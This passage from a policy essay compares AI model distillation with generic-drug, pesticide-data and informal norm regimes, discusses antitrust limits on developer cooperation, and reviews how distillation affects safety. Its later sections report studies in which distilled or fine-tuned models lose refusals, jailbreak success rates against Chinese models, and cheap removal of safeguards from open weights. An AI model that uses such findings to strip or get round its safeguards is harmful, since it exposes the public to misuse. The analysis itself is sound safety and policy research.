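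In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court held that such deals can break competition law. The FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission* reports that settlements restricting a generic and paying its maker more than modest legal costs fell from 33 in the 2012 fiscal year to 15 the next year and none in 2021. But the payments may have changed form. FTC staff found 23 settlements from 2018 to 2021 that limited how much the generic maker could sell, which can keep prices high for both companies. In September 2026 a federal judge let a case over the cancer drug Revlimid go ahead on the similar theory that the challengers were rewarded with a higher price per unit (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026)). The judge had to assume at that stage that the buyers' allegations were true.

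The Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that favours strong patents, defends patent settlements in *Myths vs. Facts* (2026). It cites Aubagio, a multiple sclerosis drug whose generics arrived in 2023 although some of its patents ran until 2034. This assumes the later patents would have survived a challenge. A settlement without a payment can reflect each side's chances in court, but a payment to the generic maker suggests the originator is buying more delay than its patent justifies.

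Originators say that generic makers have abused the rules as well. Grabowski and colleagues found that 93% of drugs with large sales faced a patent challenge before generics arrived, and that the challenge came six years after launch on average. Critics quoted by Hemphill and Sampat think that generic makers file speculative challenges because a few wins pay for all the losses. Hemphill and Sampat have some sympathy with this view, but they found that challenges fall mainly on weak, late-expiring patents. The two sides' tactics have largely cancelled out, and the time before a generic wins approval has stayed between about 12 and 14 years since 2000.

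The generic makers' alleged price-fixing is harder to defend. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Court Approval for Nationwide Settlements* (2026), nearly all American states and territories have accused almost 50 manufacturers of fixing prices and dividing up customers for hundreds of drugs. Two of the manufacturers agreed in October to pay a total of about $1 million. If the states are right, buyers lost some of the savings that copying was supposed to bring.

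### Paying to rely on a rival's tests

Pesticide law comes closest to licensed distillation. A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. A later applicant with a similar product can rely on those tests if it offers to pay for them.

In 1972 Congress let companies use a rival's pesticide test data if they paid compensation, with the EPA setting the price when the companies disagreed. Originators could withhold anything that counted as a trade secret, and they persuaded courts that this included most of their data. Congress rewrote the rule in 1978. An originator now has exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. A rival may use other data during the 15 years after submission if it offers compensation, and may use them free after that. If the two companies can't agree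 on a price, either can demand binding arbitration. An originator that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its test data and argued that the government was taking its property. A trial judge agreed that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data.

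| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Whether rivals' use is a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing definite | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use of trade secrets | Possibly, if arbitration pays too little |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only the new periods and compensation | No |

The Supreme Court reasoned that a company accepts a bargain when it submits data to obtain a registration, knowing the conditions. It also held that sparing rivals from duplicating research served the public, even though the rivals gained most directly. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court upheld binding arbitration with little review by judges.

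### India and the TRIPS agreement

A country can also let its companies copy foreign inventions. India's Patents Act of 1970 abolished patents on medicines themselves and allowed only short ones on the process of making them, so an Indian company could sell a foreign firm's drug if it found another way to make it. India built a large generic drug industry this way. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of HIV drugs for about $350 per patient a year, when the branded versions cost more than $10,000.

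The TRIPS agreement, part of the treaty package that created the World Trade Organization, ended this arrangement. From 1995 it required members to grant patents on products in every field of technology, and India had until 2005 to comply for medicines. India softened the change with two rules. Companies already making a newly patented drug could often continue if they paid a reasonable royalty, and a new form of a known drug could be patented only if it worked better than the old one. In 2013 India's Supreme Court used the second rule to refuse Novartis a patent on a form of its cancer drug Glivec.

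Economists disagreed beforehand about how much patents would hurt Indian patients. *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, 2006) used sales of one family of antibiotics to simulate the disappearance of Indian copies. It estimated that India would lose about $305 million a year, mostly because patients would pay more or go without, while foreign companies would gain only about $20 million. *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016) studied the actual change and found that prices rose by only 3 to 6% on average when a drug received an Indian patent, with larger increases for newer drugs. The two results are compatible because most of the copies removed in the simulation could stay on sale in practice.

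Research increased less after TRIPS than its supporters had hoped. In *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, Kyle and McGahan (2012) found that companies did more research on a disease when many people had it in rich countries with patent protection. Patents in poorer countries were not followed by more research on the diseases most common there. If AI is similar, protecting developers in the countries where they earn most of their revenue would encourage far more research than preventing the use of copies elsewhere.

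TRIPS also requires some protection for secret test data, but governments still disagree about whether this means a fixed period of exclusivity. No comparable treaty covers model outputs. TRIPS gave India ten years to adjust, and a treaty on model outputs with a similar delay would be of little use to the developers of models now on sale.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Generic drug makers and AI developers that distill another company's model both save money by using knowledge that someone else paid for. A generic maker adds nothing to the drug, as the law requires, but a distiller may combine what it copied with its own research. The other differences between the two cases make drug law hard to adapt to distillation.

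| | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a copy before sale in the United States | The FDA | Nobody |
| What the copier reproduces | A defined molecule | Some of the original's abilities |
| Test of equivalence | Absorption in the body | None agreed |
| How the copier uses the original | Cites its trials in an application | Trains on its answers, often secretly |
| Commercial life | 12 to 14 years before a generic | Most revenue share gone in months |

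An exclusivity period for model outputs would forbid rivals to train on a model's answers for a fixed time after its release. It could give honest customers a clear date on which they may start. The developer would have to register the model to start the clock, and somebody would have to decide how long the period should be. A drug with a new ingredient gets five years of data exclusivity out of about 13 on the market. The same proportion of a 12-month life would be

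$$12 \times \frac{5}{13} \approx 4.6\text{ months}.$$

A delay of 4.6 months is about how far the best open models already trail the frontier, though a copier that waited that long would need more time to collect answers and train on them. In the earlier example, where a developer's monthly margin falls from 200 to 60 when a copy arrives, this delay is more than the developer needs if every project succeeds, but only half of what it needs if half of its projects fail. A regulator would therefore need to know how often research fails, and developers keep that information private.

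The regulator would also have to define what counts as a new model. Drug law gives five years of exclusivity only to an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. AI developers release updates every few months, and if each update started a new period of exclusivity, rivals might never be allowed to learn from a current model. A developer could also pay a maker of open models to delay competing, much as drug companies paid generic makers.

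Proving a violation would be even harder. A generic maker names the drug it is copying because it wants to rely on the originator's clinical trials, but a developer that distills a model gains nothing by naming the original. The regulator would need the power to inspect training data, and statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another might help it decide where to look.

A compensation rule on the pesticide model would avoid a ban and let rivals train on the answers for a fee, but arbitrators would have little to guide them on the amount. Monsanto could show what its tests had cost. For a set of 800,000 answers, the size of the one used to distil R1, an arbitrator might choose any of these measures (the $50 and the $1 billion are invented):

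| Basis for the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| The answers' price through the API, at $25 per million tokens | $100,000 |
| What people would charge to write them, at $50 each | $40 million |
| Half of a $1 billion development cost | $500 million |

The copier has normally paid the first amount already, and under the third it would pay for many abilities it didn't copy. The second seems closest to the pesticide rule because it measures the work the copier avoided, but it leaves out the sales the developer loses to the copy.

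AI developers might also be able to challenge such a rule as Monsanto did. Monsanto lost on its newer data because it had accepted the conditions in exchange for a registration, but an AI developer doesn't need a registration to sell its model. The government could offer something else in return, such as access to federal contracts. Developers would also have to show that the rule takes something they own, which is doubtful when their terms give customers the rights to the model's answers.

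Pesticide companies pay their rivals because the EPA can refuse or cancel a registration if they don't. An American start-up might pay for training rights to avoid a lawsuit. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights needs nobody's approval, and the American government could pressure it only indirectly, through the cloud companies that host its models and the businesses that use them.

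## Whether rival developers can set and enforce shared rules

AI developers have no regulator that can penalize copying. But people in some trades limit copying with almost no help from regulators or courts, because colleagues stop cooperating with anyone who copies.

### Chefs, comedians and steelmakers

Chefs can rarely patent a recipe, copyright doesn't cover a list of ingredients, and few chefs protect their methods as trade secrets. Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, studied how leading French chefs manage without these rights. They interviewed ten chefs and collected questionnaires from about 100, all from Michelin-recognised restaurants.

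The chefs interviewed all held three norms. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, must not pass on a colleague's secret without permission, and must credit whoever developed an important recipe. In the questionnaires, chefs were significantly more likely to refuse information to colleagues who they thought would break these rules. One said of a chef who copies exactly that "we will not talk to this chef anymore". The evidence is self-reported, and most of those asked didn't reply (the writer David Bollier puts the number of questionnaires sent out at 485), so the study may overrepresent chefs who care about copying.

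Stand-up comedians have copyright in their jokes, but suing over one costs more than it is worth. Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no copyright suits between rival comedians. In long interviews with comedians, they found norms that go further than the law by treating the idea of a joke as property, as well as its wording. If one comedian thinks of the premise and another the punchline, the first owns the whole joke. Comedians punish a thief by badmouthing him, then by refusing to work with him, and occasionally by hitting him.

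The United States has several thousand comedians, and many will never meet. Oliar and Sprigman think the norms against stealing jokes work anyway because comedians watch each other's acts and news of a theft travels quickly among them and their fans. Until the 1960s, comedians took each other's jokes freely and put their effort into delivery, which was harder to steal. As the norms developed, comedians wrote more original and personal material. This change may have strengthened the norms in turn, since a personal joke is easier to recognise when somebody steals it.

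For an earlier study, *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American minimills, which make steel from scrap. At nearly all the mills he studied, engineers gave proprietary know-how to engineers at competing mills who asked for help, and expected help in return.

In his explanation, this makes sense when the know-how is useful but not decisive. Suppose a piece of know-how is worth $r$ to any mill that has it, and a further $\Delta$ to a mill that is the only one to have it. If two mills with one piece each swap, both get $2r$. If both keep quiet, each gets $r+\Delta$. A mill that takes the other's know-how and gives nothing back gets $2r+\Delta$, so cheating pays in a single exchange. But suppose that cheating ends the relationship, and that honest mills have a probability $\delta$ of trading again after each exchange. Sharing is then better when

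$$\delta r > \Delta.$$

If a furnace setting is worth 100 to either mill and 20 more to a sole owner, the mills should share it as long as they have more than a one-in-five chance of trading again. If it is worth 150 more to a sole owner, they should never share it. For an AI developer, details of a fraudulent account are probably like the first case, while a new training method is much too valuable to share.

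### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

The leading American developers are a small group. Their researchers move between companies, and several of the companies buy computing power from one another, so the developers expect to keep dealing with each other.

Copying is much harder to detect among AI developers than in restaurants or comedy clubs. An audience hears a stolen joke, but developers keep their training data private, and Musk's admission about xAI came only in court. Any punishment deters less when discovery is unlikely. If copying saves a developer $50 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, getting caught must cost the developer more than $500 million to deter copying.

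A developer may not lose much if other developers despise it. Unlike chefs, who need their colleagues' advice, AI developers need customers, and nearly 200 American start-ups lobbied to keep Chinese models despite the accusations of copying. Fauchart and von Hippel note that people conform less when they don't need a group's approval, either because their status is very high or because they don't intend to stay. A market leader could ignore its rivals' disapproval, and so could a Chinese developer that American companies already refuse to serve.

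Fauchart and von Hippel cite game theory by Bendor and Swistak, who found that a norm is stable only if people the offence didn't hurt also punish the offender, and punish anyone who doesn't join in. Otherwise each bystander leaves the trouble and expense to somebody else.

### Rules that developers accept or dispute

Four possible norms bear on copying, and developers hold them with very different degrees of conviction.

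| Norm | How developers treat it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Let rivals test your model | Broadly accept it, but dispute what counts as testing | The model's owner, in part |
| Name the models that taught yours | Some do, mainly when the teacher has open weights | Hardly anyone |
| Don't train on outputs whose owner forbids it | Most frontier developers demand it, and many developers probably ignore it | Hardly anyone |
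| Tell customers when you weaken their answers | Researchers demand it, but US agencies advise secrecy towards suspected distillers | Seldom the customer |

Thinking Machines disclosed that it had used Kimi's outputs, which the model's licence allowed. A developer that disclosed it had trained on Claude's outputs could be admitting to a breach of contract, so if disclosure is voluntary, developers will mostly disclose copying that nobody objects to.

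Anthropic's quick retreat over Fable 5's secret limits suggests that disapproval can change an AI developer's behaviour. But Anthropic had described the limits in its own documentation, and the people who objected were customers it wanted to keep. Developers that distil a rival's model without permission usually don't disclose it, and the people who object usually aren't customers they want to keep.

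Developers have also punished each other directly. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

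Both companies therefore endorsed the norm on testing but disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone beyond it. It is hard to say where acceptable testing ends, because a developer that learns where a rival's model does better also learns what to work on next. Despite the dispute, the companies published the results of safety tests on each other's models later that month. Each had relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests. No other developer is known to have joined in punishing OpenAI, so this was retaliation by one company rather than the collective punishment that Bendor and Swistak describe.

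### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing American developers have to a guild. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share certain information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks;
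- threats, including suspected attackers and their methods;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that Forum members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. This progress update gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much they shared.

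Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One person told Bloomberg that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation causes billions of dollars a year in lost profit, but the report doesn't explain how they reached that estimate.

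Two months later Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports his testimony, also says that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. These accounts are compatible if members share information about what a campaign looks like and then decide separately how to respond.

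Comparing notes could help a great deal. Take the earlier detector, which flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else, and suppose that three developers each run it on the same million customers, of whom 100 are distillers. If they can tell which accounts belong to the same customer, they get these results:

| Flagged by | Distillers | Honest customers | Share who are distillers |
|---|---|---|---|
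| One developer | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two developers | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| All three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that distillers use all three services and leave details that the developers can match. It also assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, which they often won't. A research group that sends thousands of test questions to every leading model will look like a distiller to all three developers. Pooling would therefore hinder benchmarking, which developers say they want to permit.

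The shared database of hashed prompts that Remler and Hayum propose would catch only copiers who reuse exactly the same prompts, because changing one word gives a completely different hash. Developers could look for similar prompts instead, but they would then have to reveal more about what customers wrote.

### Why one developer's defence can hurt another

A company copying models can switch to another developer when one resists. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their copying campaigns over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes. Zhipu allegedly moved from Fable to models with weaker safeguards, sending some of its requests to another American company.

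Suppose three developers have models that are equally useful to copy, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a copier out. If these chances are independent, the copier fails everywhere only

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of the time. When it does get in somewhere, all three developers face the resulting cheap model. A developer that improves only its own defences therefore gains less than it might expect, and makes its rivals more attractive targets.

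Even so, a developer may not want to warn its rivals. Reporting a campaign takes staff and lawyers' time and reveals where the developer's defences failed. If a report costs the developer $1 million and saves each of the three developers $600,000, the group gains $800,000 but the reporting developer loses $400,000. It will report only if it expects useful warnings in return, much as the steel engineers expected help.

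A new legal duty could also discourage companies from reporting to each other. In slides for NIST's May workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger an obligation to report to a regulator. Under such an arrangement, a company might withhold information from its peers to avoid an official investigation.

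Since the late 1990s, American banks, power companies and other industries have run centres that collect and share warnings about computer attacks. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) proposes that AI developers build on channels like these instead of creating new institutions. The centres are a good precedent for the legal and technical arrangements, but sharing information about distillation is harder. Banks can all block the same malicious file, but a request for a worked solution may come from an honest student. A distiller is also a competing developer and might want to join the centre, a problem banks don't normally have with criminals.

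The Forum's small membership also limits it. According to Just Security, SpaceXAI and all start-ups are outside it, although the security agencies list SpaceXAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. The agencies also want cloud platforms and API resellers to compare activity, since a campaign may pass through them without any developer seeing who the real customer is. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

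### What competition law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Companies run a fairly low legal risk when they exchange lists of stolen cards or suspicious network addresses, but a much higher one when they discuss prices or release dates, or agree on which customers to refuse.

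Company lawyers say they are unsure where the boundary lies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask either agency about a specific plan, but Just Security says an answer often takes months. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

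Just Security's writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in finding the present law inadequate. They admit that competition and personal rivalries may also keep developers from cooperating. Legal worries give developers a convenient reason not to help a competitor, and it is hard to know how much they would share without those worries.

Cybersecurity offers an encouraging precedent. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law didn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about computer attacks. Companies remained nervous because the announcement didn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and in 2015 Congress passed a law explicitly protecting such sharing. Neither the announcement nor the law clearly covers sharing information about distillation.

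### The suit over slowing AI

Private plaintiffs have since shown they are willing to sue. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on 18 September, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow development and improve safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead the other companies or their AI work, publicly agreed the same day. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit.

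According to the longer version of Huamani's story, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to an agreement. They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Public support for a proposal is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and both statements asked for government involvement. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, whereas Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

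AI companies' request for antitrust exemptions has been poorly received. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

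The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November about an agreement to slow or coordinate AI releases for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected anonymous answers without saying how many experts gave each one. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding, which they said endangered the public.

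Cooperation against distillation raises an easier question than the one the Chamber asked about slowing AI. An agreement to slow down deprives customers of something they might have bought, but developers that help each other catch false accounts can still compete for every honest customer. Guidance limited to fraud could therefore be much simpler.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays. The information would have to concern distillation from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, and companies would have to tell the Justice Department about a delay beforehand. A company that relied on the Act would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address the risks the Act lists. Gold (2026)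 reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### When joint defence becomes a boycott

Chefs and comedians enforce their informal norms by refusing to deal with offenders. AI developers have the least freedom to use this punishment, because American courts may treat an agreement among competing companies to refuse to deal with someone as an illegal boycott.

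In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a very similar arrangement was illegal. Copyright did not protect dress designs, so the Guild, a group of American dressmakers, agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It sent people to inspect the shops and fined members who broke the rules. The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if state law had treated the copying as wrong.

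Suppose Anthropic finds an American start-up training on Claude's answers under its own name. Anthropic can close the account, and OpenAI and Google can each decide whether to keep selling to the start-up. If all three agree not to sell to it, they look much like the Guild. Their agreement could also do more damage than the copying, because the start-up may need a frontier model for its ordinary work.

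Developers can reduce this danger by sharing evidence of fraud, such as stolen cards and false identities, and letting each company decide how to respond. They could also let qualified smaller developers join and give customers a way to challenge mistaken reports. The Forum's 2025 agreement is a reasonable start because it covers threats to security and public safety. It is not clear that the agreement should also cover a start-up that has only breached a ban on training competing models.

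American antitrust law largely protects joint lobbying, even when companies hope to weaken a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers in July about powerful open-weight models. Closed developers stand to benefit if the government scrutinises open ones more closely. The warnings may still be right, and OpenAI also signed Microsoft's letter in favour of open weights. But a badly written law might give developers much the same result as a boycott they can't organise.

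### How a club can affect outsiders

The Forum's members can agree on rules for themselves, but most of the companies they accuse of copying are outside the group and in another country. The members already refuse many Chinese customers, so they have little cooperation left to withdraw as a penalty. Sharing information better would still make it more expensive for those customers to get access under false names.

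Sharing information would do less to stop copiers that buy other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that this trade is harder to deal with. If a data vendor collects transcripts from many ordinary users, the developers may see nothing unusual to share.

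Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another source of power because their cloud services host other companies' models. They could agree not to host models they believe were distilled without permission. Such an agreement would risk an antitrust suit and hurt American businesses that use those models. Anyone with enough hardware could still download the weights and run them.

Governments could impose rules on outsiders, which private companies can't do. The AI Cyber Defense Act would aim its voluntary standards at copiers from China and three other countries, and Johnson reports that NIST's director could designate others. The standards would help developers defend themselves against foreign copiers, but they wouldn't give those developers common rules for copying among themselves or give a Chinese developer any reason to comply.

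Chinese developers would follow a rule willingly only if it offered them something. The steel engineers cooperated because each had knowledge that the others wanted, and Chinese developers likewise publish methods and weights that American companies use. American developers could in principle sell them limited training rights in return for audits. But Anthropic won't sell them even ordinary access, and Sequoia's proposed licences would go only to companies in the United States and allied countries.

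## What cheap imitation does to safety

Governments have more reason to care about copying if it affects safety as well as which AI companies make money. Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that copying makes cyberattacks more dangerous, because training on a model's answers transfers its capabilities without its safeguards. Others fear that copying makes developers race harder, keep their best models to themselves, or hide information that safety researchers need. Any of these effects could occur without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

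### Why a copy can lose its teacher's refusals

A frontier developer guards against misuse of its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and having staff ban abusive accounts. The classifiers and bans are not part of the model, so nobody can copy them from its answers. A distiller could copy the refusals by asking dangerous questions and keeping the replies, but it has little reason to collect answers that contain no useful skill.

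If none of the answers in the training data is a refusal, the student model gets no training in refusing. It may also stop refusing requests it had already learned to refuse, because the same weights handle every prompt and each training step makes a direct, helpful answer slightly more likely.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an imitation of Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. They sent Meditron 48,000 medical questions and fine-tuned a Llama model on 25,000 of its harmless answers. They then tested the models on 50 harmful requests, such as one for a forged prescription. The imitation responded unsafely to 86% of them, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before fine-tuning. However, Meditron's own safeguards were poor, and the gap between it and the imitation amounts to only ten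 requests.

A larger experiment suggests that copying isn't the main cause of the loss of safety. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three small models that already had safety training. They distilled a larger model of the same family into each one, using a data set of harmless instructions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same small models on the data set's own answers, without the larger model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with on two standard tests.

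| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Distillation weakened refusals in all six rows, but ordinary fine-tuning did too, and it did slightly more damage in three of them. Much of the loss therefore comes from further training on harmless answers, whoever wrote them. The format of the training data also mattered. When the researchers left out the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, the distilled Gemma model complied with only 19.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, but it also followed ordinary instructions less well. These students learned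 from the teacher's full probabilities, which API customers rarely get, so the results may differ for a distiller that has only text.

Distillation can improve some other safety properties while worsening others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation raised a model's rate of stereotyping on ordinary prompts from 4.9% to 10.5%, but cut its leaks of private information in one kind of attack from 97% to 50%. In *DART* (2026), a student model picked up its teacher's reasoning without the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. After auditing and repair, the final model was more accurate and less toxic than the one the researchers started with. But copying safe answers may not be enough. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation meant to prevent jailbreaks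 had the opposite effect.

### Why Chinese models have weaker safeguards

Government tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models, but the tests can't show that copying is the cause. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

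In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

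In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models with their developers' outer safeguards switched on, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may add to their own services. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it is weak evidence of how distillation affected safety. To measure that effect, testers would need a version of the same model trained without answers from American models. The American security agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of copying, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks and DeepSeek's R1-0528 was not, so a developer's own safety work seems to matter a good deal.

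Z.ai held back the weights of a later model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers still got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and accuses the company of copying.

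Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The same attack would have been possible if DeepSeek had built an equally good model without copying anyone. Safeguards can also be removed from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss, whereas a distilled model offered only through an API can have all the usual filters. Copying may therefore do more harm by increasing open models' capabilities than by weakening their refusals.

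### A smaller lead and a smaller prize

Copying could also change how careful the original developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill $x$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of caution $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $x-s$ wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0. The paper's term for $e$ is enmity, but $e$ is also the prize for coming first, because it is how much more a team values its own safe victory than a rival's.

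Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses caution $s$, the runner-up can win with caution just below $s-\Delta$. It prefers this to a safe victory for the leader when

$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The most caution the leader can afford is therefore $\Delta/e$, or full caution if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1. Copying can reduce both the lead $\Delta$ and the prize $e$. With invented numbers:

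| | Lead | Prize | Leader's caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Copying halves the lead | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| It also cuts the prize by a third | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| It also cuts the prize by two thirds | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Copying makes the leader more careful only if it shrinks the prize proportionally more than it shrinks the lead. This is plausible when a company is racing for this year's sales, which a cheap copy can take away. But the prospect of copies a few months later will hardly deter a company that expects a lasting advantage from building the first superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate the benefits of racing. If they do, the prize is smaller than racers believe, even without copying.

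In this model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, usually another American developer. On the exploit-building test in the GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. If copying had raised GLM-5.2's score to 30, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would have stayed the same. A company that only copies can't finish first, because it has to wait for a rival's model to copy.

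*Racing to the precipice* also finds that more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information increase the danger. With $n$ teams whose skills are spread evenly, and $\mu$ no larger than $e$, the winner's average caution is

$$\frac{\mu}{n\,e}\ \text{ if no team knows anyone's skill,} \qquad \frac{\mu}{(n+1)\,e}\ \text{ if every team knows everyone's.}$$

Two teams in a race are, on average, a third less cautious when they know each other's skill than when they don't. Cheap copying may bring more teams into the race. The copier also learns how good its rival is, though public benchmarks already reveal much of that.

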